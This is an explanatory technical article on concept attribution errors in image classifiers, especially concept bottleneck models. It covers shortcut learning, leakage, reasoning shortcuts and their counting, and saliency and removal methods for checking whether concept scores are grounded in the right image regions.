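# Concept attribution errors in image classifiers when features and human concepts are ambiguously linked

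## How a classifier's features and human concepts can fail to match

An image classifier is a program, nearly always a neural network, that takes an image and returns a label, such as a bird species, a diagnosis, or the kind of room in a photograph. People justify such labels with concepts, which are properties they can name and recognise, such as "curved beak" or "striped". Some classifiers also output concepts, which their developers present as the reasons for the label. A concept attribution error is a mismatch between the concept named and the evidence used. The label and the concept can both be right even though the concept score comes from a part of the image that no person would consult.

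*On the Concept Trustworthiness in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Huang, Song and colleagues, 2024) examines a standard bird-recognition model that predicts concepts first and then the species from those concepts. For one photograph, the model gave the concept "grey forehead" a probability of 86.4%, but a map of the image regions behind that score peaked on the bird's underparts. When Huang and colleagues removed the whole head from the photograph, the probability fell only to 82.7%. If the label for that bird lists a grey forehead, the usual test of concept accuracy counts both predictions as correct.

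### Features, concepts and shortcuts

A feature is a measurable pattern in an image, or in a network's internal activity, that a model can use to make a prediction, such as a patch of grey or the average colour of the background. *Concept-Based Explanations in Computer Vision* (Lee, Mikriukov and colleagues, 2024) lists several kinds of human concepts, including objects, parts of objects such as a beak, colours, textures, materials, and properties of a whole scene such as "sunny". Training adjusts the network until its outputs agree with the labels, and the network can use any feature that improves this agreement, so training alone does not ensure that features match human concepts.

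A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but is not the evidence people intend the label to depend on. The standard example, used throughout *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (Steinmann, Divo and colleagues, 2024), is a classifier that separates waterbirds from landbirds. Waterbirds mostly appear in front of water, so a network can do well in training by using only the background, but it then fails on a landbird photographed at a lake. This correlation exists in nature, while others come from how the images were collected, as when only the waterbird pictures carry a photographer's signature. Steinmann and colleagues also point out that whether a feature is a shortcut depends on the task. A habitat classifier, for example, should rely on the water and ignore the bird.

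### The concept bottleneck model

Much of the research on concept attribution concerns one design, the concept bottleneck model (CBM). *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen et al., 2020) gave the design its name and usual form, although earlier systems for recognising faces and animals had already predicted attributes first and classes second. A CBM computes f(g(x)), where g maps an image x to a list of scores, one for each concept, and f maps those scores to a class. The function f is usually simple, often a single linear layer. It receives only the scores, so the image can affect the model's choice of class only through them.

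Koh and colleagues tested the design on 36,369 knee x-rays, where ten clinical concepts such as bone spurs lead to a grade of arthritis, and on Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 (CUB), a set of 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, for which they used 112 attributes. They compared three ways to train the two parts:

- Independent training fits g to the concept labels and, separately, fits f to the true concept labels. Only at test time does f receive the scores that g predicts.
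- Sequential training fits g first, in the same way, and then fits f to g's predicted scores.
- Joint training fits both parts at once. It minimises the class error plus λ times the concept error, where the number λ sets how much the concepts count.

On the birds, species error was 19.9% with joint training, 24.0% with independent training, and 24.3% with sequential training. An ordinary network without the bottleneck had an error of 17.5%. All three CBMs got about 97% of the concept labels right.

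Joint training has lower error, but it also allows the class error to change the concept scores. Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, showed the effect by limiting the x-ray model to one concept at a time. A predictor given the true value of a single concept had a root mean square error between 0.59 and 0.80 on the arthritis grade, depending on the concept. Jointly trained CBMs with the same single concept had errors between 0.44 and 0.50, close to the 0.42 they reached with all ten. The single score contained far more information about the grade than the concept it was named after. This is an example of leakage, which is information about the class that reaches the prediction through concept scores or hidden values without being part of the named concepts. Independent and sequential CBMs had errors much closer to those of the predictor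 given the true values.

A CBM is meant to let users inspect the concepts behind a prediction and correct a concept to change the prediction, without retraining. *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, Debole and colleagues, 2026) illustrates such a correction with a sparrow whose species the model gets wrong because it has missed the bird's striped chest. When the user switches "striped chest" on, f returns the right species. Two studies with 705 participants, one on sparrows and one on fraudulent emails, found that support from a CBM can make people more accurate than they are alone or with only a prediction, but only when the task seemed difficult, the concepts were easy to identify and people interacted with the model.

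Both promises assume that a concept score measures the concept it is named after. *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues, 2026) explains what happens to corrections when it does not. Suppose the "curved beak" score actually follows cues to the species elsewhere in the image. When f is trained on such scores, it learns to use a high value as evidence for the species. If a person then looks at the beak and changes the score, the new value has a different meaning from the scores f was trained on, so the new prediction no longer reflects that person's judgement about the beak.

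Koh and colleagues took high concept accuracy as a sign that predicted and true concepts were aligned, but noted in a footnote that a skewed validation set could let a model score well through spurious correlations. *What's in the Bottle?* (Knab, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026) reviews more than 100 works on CBMs, many of which now take their concepts from language models and detect them with networks pretrained on images and captions. The concern in the footnote still applies. For *CBM-Bench*, Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues (2026) tested five kinds of CBM trained on concept labels and found that a model can be accurate on both concepts and classes yet have weak grounding. Grounding is the degree to which a concept score depends on the visual evidence a person would accept for that concept.

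### Two directions of attribution

Concept attribution in a CBM means finding either which image regions produced a concept score or which concepts produced the class. The first is a question about g and the second is a question about f. Margeloiu and colleagues examined both, checking, for instance, whether the tibia concept corresponds to the tibia in the x-ray and whether a black wing counts towards the class "American goldfinch". In their survey *Concept-based Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Poeta, Ciravegna and colleagues (2025) call the first kind of explanation concept visualisation and the second a class-concept relation. A sensible result for one does not guarantee a sensible result for the other, since the weights of f may give "black wing" a sensible role in identifying a goldfinch while g computes "black wing" from the bird's head.

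*Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?* (Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2024) defines a concept's local region as a minimal set of features, here pixels, that is enough to determine whether the concept is present. For "red fruit", that would be the fruit and none of the background. A model respects locality if changes outside the region do not change the concept score. Raman and colleagues distinguish locality from leakage, which concerns information about the class inside the concept scores. They also distinguish it from the study of shortcuts, because they found models that violate locality even on data that offered no shortcut.

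Saliency maps are the most common tool for finding the region a model uses. They overlay the image and show how much each part contributed to one output, such as a concept score. The simplest version uses the gradient, which measures how much the score would change if each pixel changed slightly. Integrated Gradients starts with a baseline image, such as a black one, gradually turns it into the real image, and adds up the gradients along the way. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts at the score and redistributes it backwards through the network, layer by layer, until every pixel has a positive or negative share. Grad-CAM uses a late layer of the network, which represents the image as a coarse grid of internal features. It weights those features by their influence on the score and stretches the result over the image, so its maps are blurry. Each map applies to one image and one model,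 and shows which regions influenced the score but not what the network detected there. If a map highlights a wing, for example, the score could depend on the wing's colour, its pattern, or both.

### Model errors and explanation errors

A saliency map may highlight the wrong region because the model uses the wrong evidence, or because the model uses the right evidence but the map shows it inaccurately. A model error calls for different training data or a different model. Retraining will not fix an explanation error, which calls for a better explanation method.

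The explanation itself may be wrong. Poeta and colleagues cite a finding that some gradient-based explanations may not change even after someone randomizes the network's weights. A map unchanged by this cannot show what the network learned. Margeloiu and colleagues found that their saliency maps for "wing pattern" covered the entire bird. This looks like a model error, but they also thought that existing saliency methods might be poorly suited to bottleneck models.

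The grey forehead is a stronger case because Huang and colleagues also had evidence that didn't depend on the map. When they removed the forehead, the score hardly changed. The two results agree, and a model error is much the more likely explanation, although a bird without a head is unlike anything in the training set and a network can respond oddly to such an image.

Using concepts to explain a predicted class introduces its own errors. The concept embedding model (CEM), a variant of the CBM, shows the user one score per concept but passes richer internal vectors to the part that predicts the class. Saralajew and colleagues trained a probe, a simple classifier used to test what information a set of values contains, on the displayed scores alone. It identified the species in 69.7% of test images, compared with 76.9% for the CEM itself. The same kind of probe reached 75.0% when given the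 internal vectors, so the shortfall was not due to a weak probe. Treating the displayed scores as the full explanation therefore misses part of what the model used, even if every score is well grounded.

### Where ambiguous links come from

Concept attribution errors often begin in the training data. The link between features and concepts is ambiguous when the training images and labels are consistent with more than one way of pairing features with concepts. Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2024) proposed in *Can we Constrain Concept Bottleneck Models to Learn Semantically Meaningful Input Features?* that such ambiguous links, together with inaccurate concept labels, explain why concept bottleneck models (CBMs) so often use irrelevant parts of the image.

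Some concepts always occur together. Furby and colleagues built a set of playing-card images in which each card is a concept and each poker hand is a class. In one version, the Two and the Four of Hearts appear only in the straight flush, so every image that contains one contains the other. A network can therefore predict the Four by detecting the Two without ever making an error. Models trained on this version reached an average concept accuracy of 99.99%, but their accuracy would be the same whether they predicted each of these two cards from its own features or from the other's.

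Ordinary labels also identify what is in an image but not where it is. Knab and colleagues give the example of "outdoors", which a model may associate with grass because outdoor scenes often include it. A label for the whole image doesn't rule out grass as part of the concept. Images that break the pattern, such as a paved square or an indoor garden, would rule it out, but only if the training set has enough of them.

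When a label names something that is not visible, the image has no correct region for the model to find. Furby and colleagues mention an automatic labelling method that assigned "long tail with white stripes" to a photograph of a bird whose tail is hidden. The model can match such a label only by inferring the tail from the rest of the picture, and training rewards it for doing so.

One region of an image can also carry several concepts. The colour and pattern of a wing, for example, occupy the same pixels, so outlining the wing would not separate them. Saralajew and colleagues saw a likely effect of this in a network that processes images in patches of 33 by 33 pixels. Concept accuracy was 77.2% when all concepts shared one internal vector per patch, and 90.4% when each concept had its own vector. They attribute the gap to concepts in the same patch competing for a single direction in the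 network's internal space. This explanation holds for the scoring rule they used but need not hold for every CBM.

Finally, one word can cover many appearances. Koh and colleagues cleaned up the noisy bird labels by majority vote. If more than half of the crows in the data have black wings, all crows are labelled as having black wings. As Saralajew and colleagues note, this erases differences between sexes and between plumages. Where males are brightly coloured and supply most of the photographs, females are labelled with the males' colours, so the name of a colour is also applied to birds that do not show it. Those photographs still share a species, which a network can recognise from the shape of the head or the length of the bill.

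## Why training data can leave a concept's meaning open

An example with two cues shows how an ambiguous link arises. Let A be the evidence for a concept, such as the stripes on a sparrow's chest, and let B be something else in the image, such as a dark cap on the bird's head. The label is 1 when A is present and 0 otherwise. An image can contain both cues, A alone, B alone, or neither. A rule that predicts the label from the cues assigns 0 or 1 to each of these four cases, so there are 2⁴ = 16 possible rules.

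If the cues always occur together, the training set contains only images with both and images with neither. Any rule that answers 1 for both cues and 0 for neither fits this training set perfectly, whatever it answers when only one cue is present. Four of the 16 rules do this:

| Rule | Both cues | Neither cue | A alone | B alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
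| A and B | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A or B | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

One image with A alone, labeled 1, rules out "B" and "A and B". One image with B alone, labeled 0, then rules out "A or B", leaving only "A". More images with both cues or neither would not rule out any of these meanings.

This elimination works only if the model has to fit every image. Training minimises average error, which a few exceptions barely affect. If 1% of the images contain exactly one of the cues, a model that relies on B is wrong only on that 1%. The rule "A and B" fails only on images with A alone, and "A or B" only on images with B alone, so each has an error rate of at most 1%. A large network can even remove this error by memorising the exceptional images while still using B for all the others.

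### Which cue a network uses

When several rules fit equally well, the one a model learns depends on which is easier to reach in training. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) distinguishes two properties of a cue, using definitions from Hermann and colleagues (2024). Predictivity is the share of examples in which the cue agrees with the label. Availability is how easily a model can extract the cue and use it. If A and B always occur together, both have a predictivity of 100%, so they can differ only in availability.

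Availability has no agreed mathematical definition. Some researchers count how many straight pieces a decision boundary needs to classify well using the cue. Others test how well a linear probe can detect the cue in an untrained network, or treat low-frequency patterns as simpler. Whether a chest stripe is simpler than a dark cap may therefore depend on the measure.

Simplicity bias is the tendency to learn simple functions before complex ones, or instead of them. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) describes an example from Shah and colleagues (2020) in which each image joined a handwritten digit to a small photograph. One class paired a 0 with a car and the other paired a 1 with a truck, so either half was enough to identify the class. The trained networks' predictions depended entirely on the digit, and replacing the photograph did not change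 them. The result was the same with larger networks, regularization, adversarial training and ensembles. However, according to the 2026 work, the networks' strongest spectral components show that the networks do pick up the photograph. A network may therefore learn a cue that its predictions do not depend on.

*Wormhole Dynamics in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) summarises experiments in which models used easy linear features even when harder, nonlinear ones predicted the label better. Researchers disagree about the cause. One explanation is that simple functions occupy most of the space of possible network weights, so training is likely to end at one of them. Another study found a bias towards simple functions in networks with random weights and attributed it to activation functions such as ReLU, which sets negative values to zero. If activation functions are the cause, changing the training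 algorithm would not remove the bias.

More data can change which cue a network uses, but only under certain conditions. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) treats learning as compression, in which the best rule minimizes the bits needed to describe the rule plus the bits needed to describe the labels once the rule is known. Suppose a rule based on cue A takes 500 more bits to describe than one based on cue B, but B gives the wrong answer on 1% of images and A on none. Correcting B's errors takes about 0.08 bits per image on average, so A gives the shorter total description after roughly 6,200 images. If the cues always agree in the training data, B has no errors to correct and gives the shorter description however large the training set becomes. On a partly synthetic benchmark, Marty and colleagues found that networks moved from simple to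 complex features along the same path as an optimal compressor as the training set grew.

### Reasoning shortcuts

In the two-cue example, the training data includes labels for the concept. Some models must learn their concepts from the final label alone, which leaves many more possible meanings for each concept. The theory of this problem comes from neuro-symbolic AI, which combines neural networks with logical rules. In that field, a reasoning shortcut occurs when a model misidentifies the concepts but still predicts the right labels in agreement with the rules.

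*Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a car that must stop if its camera shows a pedestrian or a red light. The training labels contain only the correct action. A model that reports a red light whenever it detects a pedestrian still stops whenever it should, and its accuracy is perfect even if the training images include every combination of pedestrians and lights. The mistake becomes dangerous when someone reuses the concepts under another rule. An ambulance may pass a red light in an emergency, but with these concepts it would also drive on when pedestrians were on the road.

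The theory describes such mistakes using four objects. Here the letter g stands for the true concepts, not for the network that predicts them:

- g is the list of true concept values behind an image, such as (7, 2) for a picture of a 7 followed by a 2.
- α is the map from the true concepts to the concepts the model reports. For each g, it averages the model's concept predictions over all images with those true concepts. If the model identifies every concept correctly, α(g) = g.
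- β is the inference layer, which turns the reported concepts into a label.
- β* is the correct rule for getting from the true concepts to the label.

When the true concepts determine the label, a model fits the training data perfectly if β(α(g)) = β*(g) for every g in the training support, the set of concept combinations that occur in the training images. This condition constrains α and β only together, so an error in one can compensate for an error in the other. It also does not constrain combinations outside the support.

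Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens*, illustrate the condition with pairs of handwritten MNIST digits. The label is whether the sum of the two digits is odd, so β*(g) = (g₁ + g₂) mod 2, the remainder after dividing the sum by 2. Let α replace each digit with its parity (1 if odd, 0 if even), which turns (7, 2) into (1, 0). The digits sum to 9 and the parities to 1, both odd. For every pair, the two sums are either both odd or both even, so a model can reduce ten digit values to two without getting any label wrong.

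In this example the model receives the correct rule. A CBM normally learns β as well. This allows joint reasoning shortcuts, where (α, β) fits the training data but the concepts, the rule, or both are not the intended ones. Suppose the training pairs include every combination except an even digit followed by an odd one. A model can then report the two parities and subtract the second from the first. This correctly gives 0 for two even or two odd digits and 1 for an odd digit followed by an even one, but for (2, 7) it gives −1, which is not a valid label.

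### Counting the solutions that fit

Bortolotti and colleagues count the deterministic joint shortcuts, in which α and β each give a single definite output, as follows:

number of joint shortcuts = Σ₍α,β₎ 1[β(α(g)) = β*(g) for every g in the support] − C

The sum runs over all deterministic pairs, and the bracket contributes 1 for each pair that fits the training data. C is the number of fitting pairs that have the intended meaning. There are several because concepts learned without concept labels have no names. A model may list them in a different order or consistently swap their values, as long as β reverses the change. For two concepts with two values each, C = 2! × 2! × 2! = 8, because there are two possible orders and two ways to name the values of each concept.

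Even two binary concepts can allow many shortcuts. Suppose the label is 1 when exactly one of the concepts is 1. If the rule is fixed, α may send each combination of concepts to either of the two combinations with the same label, which gives 2² × 2² = 16 maps. Only one is correct, so Marconato and colleagues count 15 shortcuts. If the model also learns the rule, a β that assigns label 1 to k of the four combinations allows k²(4 − k)² maps. Summing over every possible β gives 36 + 96 + 36 = 168 pairs of α and β that fit the labels, of which 160 are joint shortcuts.

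For digit parity with only a few digit values, Bortolotti and colleagues count about 60 shortcuts with a fixed rule and about 100,000 joint shortcuts. Most of this difference comes from joint shortcuts that differ only in β's output for concept values the model never predicts. Counting each group of these as one leaves about 127 joint shortcuts. In the largest version they counted, the corresponding numbers are about 260,000 shortcuts with a fixed rule and 4.2 million joint shortcuts.

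Their identifiability theorem states when none of this can happen. If the number of deterministic joint shortcuts is zero, every model that fits the data as well as possible has the intended concepts and the intended rule, apart from the order and naming of concepts. The theorem needs three assumptions:

- Invertibility means that each image determines its true concepts.
- Deterministic knowledge means that the true concepts determine the label.
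- Extremality means that the inference layer never becomes more confident in a label when the model divides its probability between concept combinations that lead to different labels.

Extremality extends the result from deterministic models to models that assign probability to several concept values. Not every CBM satisfies extremality, but Bortolotti and colleagues show that several popular designs do. Takemura et al. (2026) study the related question of when a set of explicit logical constraints allows only the intended mapping, and how much computation it takes to find out.

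The right additional examples can eliminate every shortcut. Marconato and colleagues start with two training pairs, 4 and 5 with the sum 9, and 3 and 2 with the sum 5. A model could read the 2 as 4, the 3 as 1, the 4 as 3 and the 5 as 6, and still get both sums right. Adding a pair of 5s with the sum 10 forces the model to read 5 correctly, which also determines the 4. Adding a 5 and a 3 with the sum 8 then determines the 3 and the 2. Further labels on the two original pairs can also eliminate the shortcuts. If each pair also has its product as a label, the model must find the right two digits, but it can still swap the 4 with the 5 or the 3 with the 2. A label for whether the first digit is larger than the second also leaves a shortcut if used without the product, but only the correct reading fits when both labels are added.

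### What concept labels fix

Bortolotti and colleagues tested how often models learn these shortcuts. They scored predictions with F1, which combines precision and recall and equals 1 for perfect predictions. As a check, they first trained models to predict the sum of two digits, which has no shortcuts when the network processes each digit separately. A CBM without concept labels scored 0.99 on the digits. On the parity task, the same kind of model scored 0.90 on the labels but 0.09 on the digits. A model given the correct parity rule did better on the digits but still scored only 0.43. On Clevr, a set of computer-generated scenes with cubes, spheres and cylinders, a CBM scored 0.99 on the labels and 0.19 on the concepts.

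The errors on the parity task suggest simplicity bias. Bortolotti and colleagues measured how much each model merged different digits, on a scale where 0 means no merging. Two of the models that learned their own rule scored 0.80, the same score as a model that outputs only two of the ten digit values.

They then trained a CBM on the version without even-then-odd pairs and tested two kinds of additional supervision. Concept supervision gives the model the correct digits. Rule supervision feeds the correct digits into the inference layer and trains that layer to output the correct label.

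| Additional supervision | Label F1 on combinations seen in training | Label F1 on even-then-odd pairs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Rule only | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Concepts only | 0.97 | 0.40 |
| Concepts and rule | 0.97 | 0.97 |

Complete concept supervision makes α correct, but it does not determine how β treats combinations that never occur in training. A model can recognize a 2 and a 7 correctly and still combine them wrongly. If two concepts nearly always occur together, β can also use either one, regardless of which the correct rule requires. Even with both kinds of supervision, the learned rule scored only 0.69 when Bortolotti and colleagues tested it separately on the unseen combinations, and its scores varied widely between runs.

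Concept labels guarantee a correct α only if they cover enough combinations. In the two-cue example, labels for both A and B still allow four rules for each concept, so 16 maps α are possible, including one that swaps the two concepts. Marconato and colleagues point out that, in the worst case, ruling out every shortcut requires labelled examples of every combination of concepts. The 112 binary attributes commonly used for the CUB bird photographs have about 5 × 10³³ combinations. The digit experiments avoid this problem because the network processes each digit separately, so what it learns about a 7 in one pair applies to a 7 in any other.

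Methods that need no extra labels did little on the parity task. Bortolotti and colleagues added a penalty when a decoder could not reconstruct the image from the concepts, a penalty for using too few concept values, and contrastive learning, which trains the model to give similar outputs for altered copies of the same image. Even combined, these methods did not improve the concepts or the rule beyond what concept supervision achieved. Contrastive learning reduced the merging of digits, but a model that distinguishes all ten digits can still give them the wrong values.

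### One labelled image per concept

In simple settings, very few concept labels can be enough to settle what each concept means. *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* (Galván-López, Upreti and colleagues, 2026) used one labelled image of each concept, plus altered copies of it. In one task, the model receives images of two digits and a label giving their sum. If the sum is 10, nine pairs are possible, from (1, 9) to (9, 1), and the sum alone does not determine which is correct. A labelled image of each digit provides the information needed to choose between them.

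The Soft-PNet method converts the labelled image and its copies into internal vectors and averages them into a prototype for that concept. The closer a new image is to a prototype, the more probable that prototype's concept is. Soft-PNet then selects from a precomputed list concept combinations that agree with the label, weights them by these probabilities, and trains the network towards the weighted result.

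On the sum task, digit accuracy was 96%, compared with 27% for a method that searches the valid combinations without labelled images. Each training pair had two even digits or two odd digits, while each test pair had one of each, so the model also had to handle new combinations. On 4 × 4 Sudoku boards, where the label is whether the board is valid, digit accuracy rose from 32% to 99%. An earlier method that also uses one labelled image per concept reached 85% on the sums and 99% on Sudoku, which suggests that the labelled images account for most of the gain.

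The results of removing parts of Soft-PNet are harder to interpret. Without the prototypes, the F1 score for whole Sudoku boards fell from 88.5% to 32.0%, but digit accuracy was still 90.0%. A comparison method that also considers several candidate combinations without labelled images reached only 27.1%, so something else in Soft-PNet must also help it recognise digits.

Galván-López and colleagues tested only digits and geometric shapes, and they leave real photographs to future work. Their method also requires a known rule and a representative list of valid combinations, which may be hard to produce for a complex task. In addition, a single labelled image is informative only if it separates the cues. A picture of a handwritten 7 contains almost nothing else, but a photograph of a sparrow can show both a striped chest and a dark cap. Labelling that photograph "striped chest" leaves all four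 rules from the two-cue example possible.

### From digits to photographs

Whenever several maps α satisfy the condition for a perfect fit, the labels cannot distinguish between them, whether the images show digits or birds. The guarantee is harder to apply to photographs, which often violate its assumptions. Invertibility fails when a bird's tail is hidden, and deterministic knowledge fails when two species have the same concept values. Bortolotti and colleagues note that a small set of concepts may not determine the label, while a large set of fine-grained concepts may create more shortcuts. They also caution that a model without joint shortcuts can still fail on unfamiliar data.

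Photographs are also difficult to divide into one part per concept, as researchers do with pairs of digits, because several concepts can occupy the same region. For Clevr, Bortolotti and colleagues used an object detector to crop each object before the CBM processed it. Each object still had 96 possible combinations of shape, colour, material and size, which gave about 86 million combinations for scenes with two to four objects, so they could test the learned rule on only a random sample of 100.

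However, the theory mostly counts solutions for models trained without concept labels, while many concept bottleneck models for photographs are trained with them. These labels rule out many shortcuts even when they don't cover every combination. The count also treats all solutions as equally likely, although simplicity bias makes some much more likely than others. A large number of shortcuts therefore shows that the data leave the concepts' meanings open, but not how often a network will learn the wrong ones.

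There is little direct evidence from photographs. Marconato and colleagues compare several methods on digits, synthetic scenes and BDD-OIA, a set of dashcam images with driving decisions as labels. Concept supervision and labelled prototypes each removed all shortcuts in the digit tasks and synthetic scenes, but neither did so on the dashcam images. The comparison records only whether a method removed every shortcut, so either method may still have removed some on the dashcam images.

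When a dataset has no concept labels, Marconato and colleagues suggest training several models until they all predict the task labels well and then comparing their concepts. Disagreement indicates that the training data allow more than one interpretation of the concepts. Agreement is weaker evidence that they allow only one, because simplicity bias can lead every model to the same shortcut.

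## Tracing a concept prediction back to image regions

When the training data allow several meanings for a concept, only tests on the trained model can show which one it has learned. Researchers either compute a saliency map for the concept score or remove part of the image and measure how much the score changes. A saliency map leaves the image intact but depends on a rule for dividing the score among the pixels. Removing part of the image measures the model's response directly, although the altered image is unlike those in the training set.

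### Computing a map for a concept score

The gradient ∂s/∂xᵢ of a concept's score s with respect to the pixel value xᵢ can be zero even when pixel i is part of the evidence that produced the score. In the two-cue example, the rule "A or B" can be written as s = a + b − ab, where a and b are 1 when the striped chest (A) and the dark cap (B) are fully visible and 0 when they are absent. With both cues visible, s = 1, but the gradient for a is 1 − b = 0 and the gradient for b is 1 − a = 0, so the gradient map is blank.

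Integrated Gradients avoids this by adding up gradients on the way from a baseline image x′ to the real image x:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂s(x′ + t(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dt

Here t runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the real image. If neither cue is present in the baseline, the gradient for each cue at step t is 1 − t. This integrates to an attribution of ½ per cue, and the two together account for the whole change in the score from 0 to 1. However, with a black baseline, the factor xᵢ − x′ᵢ makes the attribution of every black pixel in the photograph exactly zero, so the map cannot assign any of a "black bill" score to the bill's black pixels. Margeloiu and colleagues used random noise as the baseline for their wing maps.

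For Grad-CAM, let F_d(p) be the value of internal feature d in cell p of the coarse grid. The weight of each feature is its gradient averaged over the N cells:

w_d = (1/N) Σₚ ∂s/∂F_d(p)

map(p) = max(0, Σ_d w_d F_d(p))

Suppose the grid has four cells and two features, stripes and dark colour. If the "striped chest" score is the average over the cells of 2 × stripes + dark colour, the weights are 2/4 = 0.5 for stripes and 1/4 = 0.25 for dark colour.

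| Cell | Stripes | Dark colour | Grad-CAM value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head | 0 | 4 | 1.00 |
| Chest | 1 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Wing | 0 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Background | 0 | 0 | 0.00 |

The four values add up to the score, 1.75, and more than half of it comes from the dark head. Yan, Feng and colleagues (2026) show in *What Truly Grounds a Concept?* that when a concept score averages linear scores over the grid, Grad-CAM gives each cell's contribution up to scale, leaving out negative contributions and a constant. Standard CBMs compute their concept scores this way, so the main uncertainty for them is whether a cell's features describe the part of the image beneath it.

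Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) continues back to the pixels. If unit j in one layer has relevance Rⱼ, each unit i in the layer below receives a share in proportion to what it contributed:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ (aᵢwᵢⱼ / Σₖ aₖwₖⱼ) Rⱼ

Here aᵢ is the activation of unit i, and wᵢⱼ is the weight of its connection to unit j. In the example, the head's dark-colour feature has a relevance of 1.00. If two pixels contributed 3 and 1 to the feature's value of 4, they receive relevances of 0.75 and 0.25. Practical versions add a small number to the denominator because positive and negative contributions can nearly cancel, which would make the shares very large.

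### Removing the evidence

A removal test for a concept such as "white tail" has four steps:

1. Record the concept score for the original photograph.
2. Cover the tail with black, a blur or an average colour, and record the score again.
3. Cover a control region instead, such as a piece of wing of similar size, and record that score.
4. Subtract the fall in step 3 from the fall in step 2.

Suppose covering the tail lowers the score from 0.90 to 0.70. If covering the wing lowers it only to 0.88, the tail's effect is larger by 0.18. If covering the wing lowers it to 0.71, the tail's effect is larger by only 0.01, and the model may be using the whole bird or reacting to any damage to the image. Without the wing as a control, both results would look like evidence that the model uses the tail.

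A patch of sky would be a poor control, because covering it does less damage to the picture of the bird than covering the tail. For the removals used in training, Yan and colleagues choose as controls other annotated parts of the same object that don't overlap with the target and are closest to it in area. They also use shifted copies of the target's outline that lie at least 95% inside the object. They fill each region with a mixture of blurred image content, column averages and noise, and soften its edges.

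Any filling can still introduce its own patterns, so Alshami and colleagues avoid removal tests. They use SUB (Bader and colleagues, 2025), a test set of synthetic bird images in which an unusual attribute replaces one that the species normally has. One SUB score measures whether the model detects the new attribute, and another whether it stops predicting the old one.

### Measures of grounding

A few example maps cannot show how common an error is, so researchers compare maps with annotated regions across a dataset. Four measures do this in different ways:

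- The share of relevance inside the region, also called the energy pointing game (EPG), divides the positive map values inside the annotated region by all the positive values in the image. In the four-cell example, the chest receives 0.50 of 1.75, a share of 0.29.
- The pointing game counts a hit if the map's highest point lies inside the annotated region. The example is a miss, because the peak is on the head.
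- The Concept Trustworthiness Score (CTS) draws a window of fixed size around the peak and checks whether it contains the right part.
- The percentage of correct keypoints (PCK), a measure from research on pose estimation, counts a hit if the peak lies within a set distance of the part's annotated point. The distance is usually a fraction of the object's size. At a tolerance of 0.1, a bird 200 pixels long allows an error of 20 pixels.

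Huang and colleagues introduced CTS and define it as

CTS = (1/C) Σ_c (1/|I_c|) Σ_{x ∈ I_c} 1[the part for concept c lies inside the window in image x]

where C is the number of concepts and I_c is the set of images that show concept c. They set the window to 90 × 90 pixels and cropped every photograph to the bird, so that the window would cover a similar share of each one. In an image of 224 × 224 pixels, a common input size, the window covers 16% of the area. A peak in a random position would therefore hit a part marked by a single point about one time in six.

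Region size also affects the EPG. A map that spreads relevance evenly over the image has an EPG equal to the region's share of the area, so 0.20 is a poor result for a region that fills a fifth of the image but a good one for a region as small as a bird's eye.

Raman and colleagues measure locality without a saliency map. Write sⱼ(x) for the score of concept j on image x. Their three measures are:

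- Locality masking is the average of |sⱼ(masked x) − sⱼ(x)|. They compute it once with concept j's own region covered (relevant masking) and once with the region of a concept that does not overlap with it (irrelevant masking). A model that respects locality has a high value for relevant masking and a low one for irrelevant masking.
- Locality leakage is the largest value of |sⱼ(x′) − sⱼ(x)| that a search can find by changing only pixels outside concept j's region. Despite its name, it does not measure class information in the concept scores.
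- Locality intervention is the largest difference in sⱼ between x and any other real image with the same label for concept j.

Locality intervention keeps the images realistic but does not hold the concept's own region fixed. Two birds with striped chests can differ in how clear the stripes are, so a model that uses only the chest region can also produce a large value.

### The studies that raised the alarm

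The first warnings came from individual maps that Margeloiu and colleagues produced in 2021 for CBMs for the CUB birds. They used plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages gradient maps over several noisy copies of an image. They chose training images on which both a jointly and an independently trained model predicted the concepts correctly. The wing-pattern maps covered the entire bird, and the "leg color" maps missed the leg with all three methods. The independent model had the same problem even though its concept predictor is trained without the class error, so joint training cannot be the only cause. However, the study showed only a handful of images, with no score for the whole dataset and no removal test.

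In *Concept Correlation and Its Effects on Concept-Based Models* (2023), Heidemann, Monnet and Roscher edited the bill out of a CUB photograph. Their models still predicted, with high confidence, a black bill, an all-purpose bill shape and a bill shorter than the head. Confidence in two of the three concepts remained high after the whole head was removed. The test used one bird and no control region, but a control matters less here because it would help explain a fall in the score, and the score hardly fell.

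Heidemann and colleagues used computer-generated scenes to test removal on a larger scale, since they could render each scene again without a particular shape. They made two shapes, a torus and an icosphere (a ball with flat faces), occur together with a correlation of 0.89. Results on a test set with the same correlation did not reveal a problem, but the pointing game and the removal test both indicated that the model had not properly learned the icosphere. On traffic signs, where the digits 1 and 2 often appear together, erasing the 1 barely changed the score for either digit, while erasing the 2 changed both scores.

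Huang and colleagues found that the CTS of a standard CBM across the bird dataset was between 11.7% and 26.2%, depending on which of eight pretrained networks it used. This is close to the score expected from randomly placed peaks in images of 224 × 224 pixels. The network with the highest species accuracy, 81.5%, had the lowest CTS. Their own model compares parts of the image with learned prototypes and reached 42.4% to 70.5% without any location labels in training. However, they computed its maps from the prototypes and used a variant of Grad-CAM for the older models, so some of the gain may come from the type of map.

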